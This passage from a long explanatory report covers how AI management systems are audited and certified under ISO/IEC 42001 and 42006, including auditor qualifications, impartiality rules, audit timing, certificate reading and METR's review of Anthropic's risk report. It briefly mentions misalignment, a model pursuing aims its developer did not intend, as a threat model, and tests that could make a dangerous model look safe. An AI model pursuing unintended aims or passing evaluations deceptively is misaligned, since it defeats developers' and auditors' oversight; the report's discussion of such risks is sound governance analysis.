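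NIST's separate draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has a more practical aim. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from several "events", like those in a decathlon. An organisation starts from its own objectives and chooses events that produce data on them. B could combine its 1,000 questions with a trial in which policyholders try to make a claim, to find out whether people misunderstand answers that are technically correct. NIST closed comments on the draft on 6 October 2026.

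## Choosing qualified and impartial assessors

An assessor needs to understand the provider's AI and have no stake in the result. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules on both points for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. Laboratories, inspectors and product certifiers follow standards that aren't specific to AI, and NIST's framework doesn't set qualifications for assessors.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1

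The 2015 standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of any management system, from food safety to information security. It requires a certification body to decide what its auditors need to know, but leaves subject-specific requirements to other standards. ISO/IEC 42006 adds those requirements for AI and tightens the rules on impartiality, insurance and subcontracting. ISO explains that a certification body has to meet both standards. Accreditation bodies and peer assessors can both use ISO/IEC 42006, according to the official preview of ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025).

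ISO/IEC sells both texts, but India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has made their main clauses public in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. A certification body seeking accreditation lists which of its documents covers each clause, and the board's assessors mark each entry yes or no.

### Six areas of knowledge and three functions

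ISO/IEC 42006 divides certification work into three functions. Someone plans the audit by reviewing the application, choosing the team and calculating how much time the audit needs. The team then carries out the audit, and other people review its report and decide whether to issue the certificate. The table shows how much knowledge of each area these people need. It combines the layout of the January 2025 final draft, ISO/IEC (2025), with the details in NABCB's checklist. "None" means that ISO/IEC 42006 adds nothing to the general standard.

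| Area of knowledge | Planning | Auditing | Reviewing and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requirements, such as applying knowledge of AI and auditing | None | All | All |
| ISO/IEC 42001, related documents and certification schemes | All | All | All |
| Legal obligations for AI | All | All | All |
| AI terms, principles, methods and tools | Part | All | All |
| The client's business sector | Part | All | All |
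| The client's products, processes and organisation | None | All | All |

Planners need the least knowledge, but they decide what the audit team must know. A planner who mistakes company A for an ordinary software firm could appoint a team that has never examined a language model. The certification body can catch the mistake after the first stage of the audit, when it must confirm the team's competence.

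The certification body decides how much its auditors must know about each area. One body could require its auditors to have tested language models, while another could accept a two-day course on them. The accreditation body is the main check on this freedom. ISO/IEC 42001 gives providers similar freedom to set their own test criteria.

### What each auditor knows and what the team can share

ISO/IEC expects that few people will know everything an AI audit requires, so it distinguishes what each auditor must know from what the team can cover collectively.

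| Subject | Each auditor | The team as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The concepts in ISO/IEC 22989, and the stages of the AI life cycle | Machine learning, algorithms and data science |
| Management systems | ISO/IEC 42001, the documents it produces, and the principles of auditing | All the controls in Annex A, and how companies carry them out |
| Risks and effects | Risks that are typical of the client's sector | Risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias |
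| The client | The sector's terms, technologies and practices | The technical side of the work under audit, and software development |
| Incidents | No separate requirement | Tracing signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system concerned |

The last row may be the most useful for generative AI. Suppose a user takes a dangerous dose of a medicine on the advice of A's chatbot. The audit team should be able to trace the complaint back to a cause, such as a risk assessment that nobody updated when A added a new language.

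The team also needs knowledge of each "technical area" in the certificate's scope. A certification body can define these areas by type of AI (such as natural language processing), by application (such as healthcare), or by both. For company B, "language models in insurance" would be a sensible area. "Natural language processing" would also meet the requirement, but it includes spam filters and older translation software, which an auditor could know well without having seen a prompt injection attack.

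People who review audit reports need the same knowledge as the auditors. If someone else has reviewed the report, the person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge and doesn't need work experience with AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars anyone who took part in the audit from making the decision. Someone who knows little about chatbots could therefore sign a chatbot provider's certificate, so the reviewer's competence matters more.

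### Education, experience and outside experts

According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree
- four or more years of full-time IT or data protection work, and a year or more of work involving AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covered audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, in the past five years, including supervised work on an initial or renewal audit and on a yearly follow-up
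- continuing professional development in AI and auditing

The wording doesn't settle whether the year with AI can be one of the four.

A team leader must also have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, supervised by someone experienced in ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had that experience when the standard came out, three information security audits can count in place of three AI audits until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. A team leader in December 2026 may therefore be leading an AI audit for the first time.

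A certification body can add technical experts to an audit team. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no minimum education or experience for them, because the need differs between audits. Experts advise the auditors but cannot act as auditors, and an auditor must accompany them.

Suppose a certification body considers four people for A's audit, all with degrees.

| Background | Possible role |
|---|---|
| Twelve years in information security, 15 months on an AI project, the 24-hour course and 30 information security audits | Team leader, under the transition rule |
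| Six years as a software engineer, including two training language models, with the course and the supervised audits | Auditor |
| Five years of red-teaming language models, but no audit training | Technical expert |
| Twenty years of auditing factories, but no work in information technology | None |

The red-teamer probably knows the most about how A's chatbot could cause harm. If this expert reads A's red-team reports and concludes that the testers gave up too early, one of the auditors has to understand the point and turn it into a finding. A good team would therefore have the former software engineer work with the expert throughout.

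A certification body cannot outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another firm. It can hire individual auditors and experts, who must sign an agreement on confidentiality and impariality and disclose any links to the client. A body without language model specialists can therefore hire an individual from a red-team company, but not the company itself.

Before the audit, A can ask for background information on each member of the audit team and object to an appointment. It should use this right to check for relevant experience. A's customers don't have this right, but they can ask A to share what it learned.

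Individuals can also obtain certificates. In August 2026, PECB, a training and certification company, announced that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited its scheme for certifying ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors. Such a certificate is useful evidence of a person's qualifications, but the certification body must still evaluate whether that person can audit a particular client.

### Keeping auditors impartial

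An auditor who has advised a company on its management system has a reason to find that the advice worked. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore bars a certification body, and any organisation it controls, from selling management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars the body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from recommending specific solutions for their AI systems.

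A certification body cannot carry out internal audits for a client it is going to certify, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". The general standard recognises a gap of at least two years as a way to reduce the threat to impartiality after the certification body has done internal audits for the client, a related organisation has provided consultancy, or an auditor has personally advised the client.

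The next table applies these rules to an audit of company A in June 2027.

| What happened earlier | Can the body certify A in June 2027? |
|---|---|
| It ran a public course that A's staff attended | Yes, if it taught only generic, public information |
| It checked whether A was ready, only to settle the scope and timing of the audit | Yes |
| It told A how to rewrite its test procedure | No, because this is consultancy |
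| It carried out A's internal audits until March 2026 | Not before March 2028 |
| A related company advised A on its management system until January 2025 | Yes, because more than two years have passed |
| One of its auditors advised A until December 2025 | Yes, but without that auditor |
| It serves as A's external data protection officer | No |

During an audit, the team can still point out a weakness. It could tell A that its list of changes omits input limits, but not how to word the missing entry. This limit can frustrate a small company, which may feel that it is paying to hear about problems without getting help to fix them, but it also keeps the team from judging its own idea at the next audit.

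If a certification body sold A a red-team exercise and advised A on how to fix the problems, it would break the rule against recommending solutions. If it only listed the failures, it is less clear whether it would break the rules, which mention audits and advice but not tests of a model. A should still buy its red-teaming from someone else, because the auditors would later have to judge whether A's testing was adequate, including their own employer's work.

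The rules also bar a certification body from suggesting that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper if the client hires a particular consultancy. If a consultancy makes such a claim about the certification body, the body has to act.

Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays the certification body, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. The body has to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure doesn't compromise its decisions, but the standard doesn't limit how much of its income can come from one client. A body that earns 40% of its fees from one large developer would find it hard to withdraw that developer's certificate. A customer who depends heavily on a certificate can ask what share of the body's income comes from the certified developer.

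The certification body also needs insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss. The amount must be appropriate and proportionate to its clients' turnover, but ISO/IEC doesn't give a ratio. If "proportionate" is taken literally, a body that moves from auditing a firm with $5 million in revenue to one with $5 billion needs a thousand times as much cover, which could keep small specialist certifiers from auditing the largest developers.

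The auditor's insurance doesn't cover product liability, so it can't replace B's own policy if a policyholder loses money because of a wrong answer from B's service.

### Competence standards for other kinds of assessment

An audit is only one way to assess a provider. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 matches each kind of assessment to a standard for the people or organisations doing it. The last column gives examples for company A.

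| Activity | Competence standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measuring how often summaries contain serious errors |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Checking that the chatbot in use has the approved filters |
| Management system auditing | ISO 19011 | Auditing A for a customer, without issuing a certificate |
| Management system certification | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifying A against ISO/IEC 42001 |
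| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying a named version of the chatbot |
| Validation | ISO/IEC 17029 | Checking whether A's forecast of injuries is plausible |
| Verification | ISO/IEC 17029 | Checking A's claim that the chatbot refused 95% of weapons requests in a test |

Under the draft, most of these assessors can show that they meet their standard through accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess one another, or self-declaration. For management system auditing, the draft lists only self-declaration. ISO/IEC also allows a provider to assess its own AI system and declare that it conforms, if the scheme's rules permit this. A scheme could therefore accept a laboratory's own declaration that it meets its standard, a provider's own declaration that its chatbot conforms, or both, and readers of the result need to know which.

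Self-declaration can be appropriate when test methods are new, because a small laboratory may have a good test for prompt injection years before any accreditation body knows how to assess it. But a self-declaration gives a customer only the laboratory's word. A scheme owner could accept self-declaration for experimental tests and require accreditation for tests that decide whether a product passes.

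The table has no row for red-teaming. Testing is the closest match, but its standard, ISO/IEC 17025, suits repeatable measurements better than a search in which skilled people change their approach as they go. A scheme that includes red-teaming therefore needs its own rules on the team's skills, which the draft allows the scheme owner to add.

Two details in the draft need correcting. For validation and verification, it names ISO/IEC 17029 as the competence standard but bases accreditation on ISO 14065, which is about environmental information. It also relies on international agreements run by IAF and ILAC. Their functions passed to a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, in January 2026, according to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals. The later draft of ISO/IEC 42007 may have fixed both points.

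### Accreditation in practice

To accredit a certification body, an accreditation body reviews its documents and watches its auditors at work, a practice known as witnessing. Witnessing is the best check on competence, because a certification body with excellent training records can still have auditors who ask poor questions. In September 2025, UKAS reported that it was witnessing audits in the UK, the US, China and India.

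The table covers six accreditation bodies. The numbers are minimums taken from individual announcements, except for the Australian and New Zealand total.

| Accreditation body | Dates | Certification bodies |
|---|---|---|
| ANAB, United States | Programme opened January 2024; first accreditation September 2024 | At least 6 |
| RvA, Netherlands | Accredited BSI by December 2024 | At least 2 |
| UKAS, United Kingdom | First accreditation November 2025 | At least 3 |
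| NABCB, India | Regional recognition since August 2025 | At least 1 |
| Standards Council of Canada | First accreditation by September 2025 | At least 1 |
| Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand | Total reported September 2026 | 4 |

In the US, 15 certification bodies had applied to ANAB, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, when ANSI described the programme in 2024. Schellman (2024) was the first to be accredited. DQS (2026), BSI and ControlCase have since announced their own accreditations, as has DEKRA in *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio has been accredited too.

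The Dutch council, RvA, accredited BSI by 9 December 2024, according to BSI (2024), and has also accredited DNV.

In Britain, UKAS started with a pilot. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completion and 12 more were applying. BSI was the first to finish. CEPA dates its accreditation to January 2026, but ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported it on 25 November 2025. LRQA and ISOQAR followed. In March, Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation. The pilot is over, but UKAS still accepts applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

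CRN Asia's *Mphasis achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification for responsible AI governance* describes a certificate that TÜV SÜD South Asia issued in India under NABCB accreditation. APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025) shows that NABCB joined the regional arrangement for AI management systems on 12 August 2025. Members accept one another's accreditations, so a certificate from India should be as valid in another member's country as it is in India. Lagonsin (2026) gives the Australian and New Zealand total in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

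Some of these accreditations predate ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body, MHM Advisory, against a draft and was moving it to the final text in September 2025. ANAB now lists the 2025 edition among its requirements, as do NABCB's April 2026 criteria (NABCB, 2026). A buyer who holds a certificate from 2024 can ask whether the certification body has since passed an assessment against the final text.

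Accreditation is also little evidence that a body knows a particular kind of AI. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (January 2026) states that the board will not divide its accreditation into sectors, so the same accreditation could cover a body that has audited only factories with camera systems and one that specialises in chatbots. NABCB does require each body to define the knowledge it needs for each client, but a buyer can't see those definitions on a certificate.

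A buyer should check that the accreditation body's own directory lists the certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, because many firms are accredited only for information security. The entry should also name the legal entity that issued the certificate. For example, TÜV SÜD South Asia had NABCB accreditation while TÜV SÜD America was still on ANAB's applicant list in late September 2026. Such lists can be out of date. ControlCase was still on the same list six weeks after its accreditation took effect.

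Unaccredited firms also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Sartoretto quotes Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, who cautions against such cheap offers, and BSI mentions fears of a "wild west" in its announcement. Both companies compete with the firms they criticise, but their concern is still valid because nobody outside an unaccredited firm has confirmed that its auditors meet any of the rules on knowledge or impartiality.

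### Assessors without set qualifications

NIST's framework also calls for independence, but much more loosely. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. In the Generative AI Profile, MS-1.3-003 suggests verifying that people who run structured feedback exercises aren't directly involved in developing the same model. NIST doesn't specify education, years of experience or a waiting period after consulting work. An assessment by A's own test team, or by a consultant who had advised A the week before, could satisfy MEASURE 1.3.

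The NIST AI RMF leaves the choice of assessor largely open, which suits a voluntary framework that a five-person company might use. But if a contract requires only "an independent assessment under the NIST AI RMF", the provider can choose almost anyone. The contract should also state what the assessor must know and which past dealings with the provider would disqualify an assessor.

A similar question has come up in US legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

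If a law relies on outside evaluations but lets anyone provide them, a developer can comply by choosing an inexperienced or friendly evaluator. There is still a reasonable case against licensing evaluators now. Nobody has agreed on what a licensing exam should cover, and some of the most skilled testers work in small research groups that might struggle with the paperwork. Large audit firms would find it easier to get licences, whether or not they understood the models. Even without licensing, a law could require evaluators to publish their qualifications, their methods and details of any money they receive from the developer. That would cost little and would let others judge how far to trust the result.

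### Whether an auditor can judge a frontier model

Someone who meets every rule in ISO/IEC 42006 may still not be able to judge a frontier model, one of the most capable models in existence. The standard requires at least one year of work related to AI, but an auditor could spend that year managing a database for an image classifier. None of the rules requires an auditor to have run a benchmark or a red-team exercise.

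Suppose a developer tests whether its new model helps beginners with a dangerous biological task. Volunteers using the model do no better than volunteers using a search engine, and the developer releases it. An auditor can check that the test took place before the release, that it followed the written plan and that the right manager approved the result. Even if the records are in order, a specialist might notice that the volunteers had only an hour, or that the testers used a version of the model that refused most questions. Either fault could make a dangerous model look safe.

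ISO/IEC 42001 auditors assess how an organisation works rather than judging its model. The certificate isn't a safety rating, and it has to state that it doesn't authorise labels on products. Auditors' technical knowledge still matters, because one objective of the audit is to check that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment. An auditor who can't recognise a badly designed test may accept a risk assessment based on it.

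Technical experts can supply some of the missing expertise, but the rules don't require one for every frontier developer or set a standard for choosing them. Many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that build them. The two-year gap applies to consultants, while a former employee must disclose the connection, and the certification body can use that person only if it can show there is no conflict of interest. But someone who last worked on frontier models two years ago may know little about how current ones fail.

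Accreditation bodies have the same shortage. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee, hired specialists under contract and publicly invited more experts to contribute. An accreditation body's assessors will have trouble judging whether an auditor understands frontier models if they don't understand the models themselves.

The Standards Council of Canada's pilot, which tried out audits of organisations alongside reviews of individual AI products and services, suggests a more promising answer. Sartoretto reports that the council found ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" and concluded that, where risks are higher, the standard should be combined with schemes for particular sectors or uses, as in forestry and food safety. These schemes add sampling rules and criteria that an assessor can test, so less depends on each auditor's interpretation. For a frontier model, specialists could specify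 how much time volunteers must get and which version of the model to test. An auditor with no training in biology could then check those points.

This works only if the written criteria are updated as models change. Criteria from early 2025 might not cover agents that search the web during a test. Someone with current technical knowledge still has to revise the criteria and notice when a developer has met them all but missed the danger.

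Deep knowledge of models isn't enough either. A skilled red-teamer may keep poor records, test only what is interesting, or hope for a job at the company under review. The rules on impartiality, sampling and separate decision-makers exist because experts in other fields have had the same weaknesses. For a frontier developer, it makes sense to have auditors examine the organisation and specialists examine the model, with each group reading the other's report. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 is compatible with this, as it allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work.

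Customers can ask for the extra competence themselves. A contract between an insurer and company A could include this term:

> The assessment team includes at least one person who has designed or run safety tests on large language models within the past 18 months and has not worked for or advised Company A in the past two years. This person examines Company A's test plans and a sample of full test records. The report presents this person's findings separately, including any that the rest of the team did not accept.

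Under the last sentence, the lead auditor can't drop a technical concern just because it doesn't correspond to a clause of ISO/IEC 42001. The term would raise the price of the assessment, and in some countries A might have trouble finding anyone who qualifies. It would be excessive for a recipe assistant, but when a model might help someone make a weapon, an assessment without such a person leaves the developer to answer the most important question.

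## Carrying out the audit and reading the certificate

In an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit, auditors first read a company's documents and then check whether its staff follow them. If the company passes, it gets a certificate that normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, as given in NABCB's checklist. The dates for company A are invented.

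| Step | What happens | Company A's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A describes its scope, sites, staff, suppliers and any consultants it used | January 2027 |
| Stage 1 | The lead auditor studies the design of the management system and A's readiness | 5–6 April 2027 |
| Stage 2 | The audit team checks whether A does what its documents describe | 17–20 May 2027 |
| Decision | Someone who took no part in the audit grants or refuses the certificate | 10 June 2027 |
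| Surveillance | Auditors return for shorter visits | By 10 June 2028, and again in 2029 |
| Recertification | Auditors examine the whole system again | Before 10 June 2030 |

### Application and scope

The certification body reviews the application to decide whether it has the right people to do the audit. If it declines the application, it has to give its reasons. Before the audit, it asks A which material A can't show the auditors, such as source code, raw data or sensitive test records. If the auditors can't do their work without that material, the audit can't go ahead until A agrees to some form of access. For example, A could let one auditor read its most dangerous red-team findings in a locked room.

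ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to certify only part of itself, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". If A left out the research division that trains its models, an auditor could reasonably object that training is a significant process for a chatbot. If a service outside the scope connects to one inside it, A's risk assessment has to cover the connection.

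### Audit time for 40 people

Certification bodies measure audit time in auditor days, so two auditors working for three days make six. The starting figure depends on how many people work on the AI life cycle and on the company's roles. Sensiba publishes the figures, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. Four of its rows show how they change with size:

| People | Producer | Developer or provider | Several roles |
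|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |

Company A has 40 people and is both a producer and a provider, so its starting figure for audit time is 11.5 days. Sensiba adds that a company can use its "higher-value role" for an estimate, which would give 8.5 days. Company A should ask the certification body which figure it used and why, since the difference is about a quarter of the audit.

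NABCB's checklist confirms that certification bodies must use Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 to determine audit time, but it doesn't reproduce the figures. The figures here therefore come only from Sensiba's page, so a contract should cite the annex itself.

The length of the audit depends on headcount as much as on role. Sensiba counts contractors and part-time staff as full-time equivalents, and includes people who support the system indirectly, such as IT and cybersecurity staff. If A's count of 40 omits six such people, the correct total is 46 and the audit grows to 13 days. If A certified only its 15-person product division as a provider, the audit would take 4 days. A company that wants a cheap audit therefore has a strong reason to choose a narrow scope.

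The certification body then adjusts the starting figure. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, scores factors such as regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties, and turns the scores into percentages. NABCB's checklist has similar but more general factors, and also includes the number of sites and the results of earlier audits. Neither source gives the actual percentages. If sensitive uses added 20%, for example, A's audit would take 13.8 days.

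A certification body can divide the calculated time among its auditors as it likes, but it can't reduce the total. It must also record its reasons for the figure. If a firm offers to audit all of A in five days, A should ask to see the calculation.

The rules are less clear about technical experts. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, their time doesn't count towards the duration of the audit, but ISO/IEC 42006 states that the times in Annex A relate to the audit team and "potential technical experts on site". A certification body could read that wording as permission to replace a day of an auditor's time with a day of an expert's. The safer reading is that a language model expert's time is additional to the 11.5 days.

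### Stage 1: the documents

Stage 1 usually takes two days, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide from the certification body LRQA for its clients. The auditor interviews senior managers and reads the AI policy, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability, and records of internal audits and management reviews. The client then receives a report on anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2.

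This stage can save a company from an expensive failure. Suppose the auditor notices that A's risk assessment covers the chatbot but not the API. A can fix this before May, and the certification body must consider how long A needs when it sets the date for stage 2. If the problems are serious, the certification body can postpone or cancel stage 2.

The certification body reviews the stage 1 report before going ahead with stage 2. LRQA has someone outside the audit do this, but ISO/IEC 42006 also lets the lead auditor confirm that the stage 2 team is competent.

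### Stage 2: what auditors sample

In stage 2 the auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. LRQA also checks that the company has completed at least one internal audit and one management review covering the whole scope. If the certification body has analysed the risks, auditors can do some of this remotely, and the report must state that they did.

A's 11.5 days might consist of two days for stage 1, eight for stage 2, and one and a half for writing the report and discussing the findings. Eight auditor days are about 64 hours. If half of that goes on the clauses and A has adopted all 38 controls in Annex A, the auditors have about 50 minutes for each control. They can't read everything in that time, so they take samples. At company A they might:

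- choose several changes to the chatbot and look for the test record and approval behind each one
- follow a few users' reports of harm from arrival to reply
- compare a sample of risk assessments with the Statement of Applicability
- ask testers to explain the procedure, then watch them use it

A small sample can miss a problem. Suppose A made 60 changes in a year and released three of them without the required test. An auditor who picks five changes at random has a 77% chance of seeing none of the three. With 20 changes, the chance is still 29%. Auditors must therefore make clear in the closing meeting and the report that the audit relied on a sample. They can improve their chances of finding a problem by choosing the riskiest changes, such as those to the medical filter, instead of picking at random.

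The auditors can visit a sample of A's offices only if the offices all do the same work, so a research laboratory and a customer support office each need a visit.

Auditors don't normally run benchmarks or red-team exercises on the model. LRQA's guide applies the term "functional testing" to controls, committees, risk assessment, reporting and complaints handling. An auditor could, for instance, submit a false answer through A's reporting button and see whether anyone responds, which would test the reporting process rather than the chatbot's accuracy. LRQA also samples controls that affect product quality, taking account of how many AI products a company has sold or how many people use them.

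The standards allow other ways of gathering evidence, so an auditor could type a few questions into the chatbot. Twenty questions would reveal a filter that wasn't working at all, but they would be far too few to show whether A meets its own 2% limit on unsupported claims. To check that limit, the auditor relies on A's tests and has to judge whether they were sound.

### Nonconformities and the decision

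When auditors find an unfulfilled requirement, they have to name the requirement and describe the evidence. They can't suggest its cause, or soften the finding by calling it an "opportunity for improvement". A finding at A might read:

> Clause 8.1 requires Company A to control planned changes. The auditors examined eight changes to the health filter. Company A released two of them, on 3 and 17 February, without the test that its own procedure requires.

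LRQA grades a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or not working, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the company can meet its objectives, the law or its customers' requirements. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet had a significant effect. Two untested changes out of eight would probably be minor if they caused no harm. Six out of eight would suggest that the procedure is written down but not followed, which is a major nonconformity.

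Before A can get the certificate, the certification body only has to review and accept A's plan to correct a minor nonconformity, but for a major one it must verify that A has corrected the problem and dealt with the cause. If it can't verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2 (by 20 November 2027 for A), it has to repeat stage 2.

A provider can receive a certificate while it still has minor nonconformities. A customer who wants to know about them can ask for the audit report, but the certification body generally can't release it without the provider's consent.

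### Surveillance and recertification

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. After that, there must be at least one each calendar year, except when recertification is due. LRQA normally visits every six months. Each audit covers internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes, and how the company advertises its certificate. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, these shorter audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls.

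A chatbot can change a great deal in the year between audit visits. The company has to tell its certification body without delay about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, the departure of key technical staff and major changes to processes, but not the release of a new model. Company A could therefore release four models between visits and report none of them, as long as it believed its processes were unchanged. A customer who wants earlier notice needs a contract that requires it.

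The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend a certificate if, for example, the company has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, but the copy on the company's website may look the same. A buyer should therefore check the certificate's status with the certification body, which must confirm it to anyone who asks.

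The recertification audit covers the whole system and must take place in the third year, before the certificate expires. The Cloud Security Alliance article puts it in year four. If the certification body can't finish in time, the certificate lapses. The body can restore the certificate within six months once it completes the outstanding work.

### How to read a certificate

Annex C of the published ISO/IEC 42006 contains a certificate template, according to the standard's table of contents in ISO/IEC (2025). The next table shows the required entries on an invented certificate for company A.

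| Entry | Company A's certificate | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Holder and sites | Company A, head office and research laboratory | Is this the company in the contract? Is the site that trains the models listed? |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Is the edition current? |
| Scope | Training, testing, release and monitoring of text models, and their provision through the API and chatbot | Does it cover the product, and the work behind it? |
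| Role | AI producer and AI provider | Does the role match what the company does for this customer? |
| Statement of Applicability | Version 4 | Will the company share this version? |
| Certification body | Name, address, mark and an accreditation symbol | Does the accreditation body's directory list this firm for ISO/IEC 42001? |
| Dates | Effective 10 June 2027, expires 9 June 2030 | Has the certification body suspended it? |
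| Labels | A statement that the certificate does not authorise labels on products | Does the company's advertising respect this? |

The role is the only entry that ISO/IEC doesn't require on the certificate. Certification bodies must identify the role when they plan the audit, and ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) advises clients to include it in the scope. A buyer would learn almost nothing from a scope of "AI services", whereas one of ISOQAR's model scopes names the role, the platform, the team that develops it, what it does, who uses it and the revision of the Statement of Applicability.

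The accreditation symbol is optional, so a certificate without one may still be accredited. A certification body can also hold several accreditations. BSI (2026), for example, has American, British and Dutch ones, so its certificates could carry different symbols.

A certificate's date can also reveal a weak claim. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so no earlier certificate can be against the published standard. The Cloud Security Alliance article describes an organisation that claimed, before the final draft was out, to be the first certified against it.

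A company may advertise that its management system is certified, but it can't suggest that the certificate covers a product. For example, it may say "Company A's AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" if it also names the certification body. It can't say "our certified chatbot", and the certification body has to act if it sees such a claim. The certificate also doesn't prove that the company complies with the law. Auditors check whether the system can help the company meet its legal obligations, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that this isn't a legal compliance audit.

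### What large providers' certificates cover

Public descriptions of providers' certificates vary in how much detail they give, and none in the table states plainly that the certificate covers model training.

| Provider | Public description | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | The system supporting ServiceNow AI, as producer and provider, under version 1.0 of the Statement of Applicability | Possibly, for its own models |
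| Salesforce | Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI | The product names don't settle it |
| Anthropic | Listed among the credentials for its commercial products | The listing doesn't settle it |
| AWS, Google and Microsoft | Parts of their AI operations | "Parts" could include or exclude it |

ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, gives the most useful description. It includes the date of the Statement of Applicability, 22 August 2025, so a customer can ask for that version. But the scope covers agents and tools that "leverage internally developed and third-party AI models", which an auditor could read as including how ServiceNow builds its own models, or only how its products use them. The producer role supports the broader reading, but a buyer should ask which reading is correct.

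The title of *ISO 42001:2023*, an entry on Salesforce's compliance site, names three products. A customer can use it to see whether Slack AI is included, but not to find out who checked the training data.

Anthropic makes its certificate available through its Trust Center, and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also lists the standard. The company's help page on certifications covers commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products such as Claude Free. A business customer shouldn't assume that a certificate covers both kinds of product, and needs to check the scope on the certificate itself to find out whether it includes training.

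Bologa's CEPA article mentions only "parts of their AI operations" for AWS, Google and Microsoft. Cloud companies sell their own models alongside other firms', so a certificate for a cloud service may be little evidence of how a particular model on it was developed. A buyer can find out by asking, "Does your certificate cover the people who choose the training data and decide when to release this model?"

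### METR's review of a claim about danger

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks whether a developer has a sound process for assessing risk. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has examined whether a developer's evidence supported a particular conclusion about risk.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR used non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover changes it expected in the public report, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion.

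METR's finding means only that the report gave readers too little reason to believe the models weren't dangerous. A certificate can't show a result like this, because a certification body grants or refuses it for the management system as a whole. A developer could therefore hold a certificate even if its argument about a particular model was weak.

Such reviews have weaknesses that certification is designed to avoid. Reviewers have no agreed standard for judging a risk argument, so another reviewer could reach a different result from the same evidence. A review also covers one claim at one time, with no yearly visits afterwards. METR's finding on the February report doesn't show whether the arguments in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report hold. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the August report covers three threats: automated research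 and development, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings. But someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous will learn more from a review like METR's than from a certificate, because certification leaves that question to the developer.

### Whether certification changes conduct

The first accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates date from 2024, so few providers can have completed a three-year certification cycle. The older standards for quality and the environment offer better evidence, although pollution and workplace injuries are easier to count than the harms of a chatbot.

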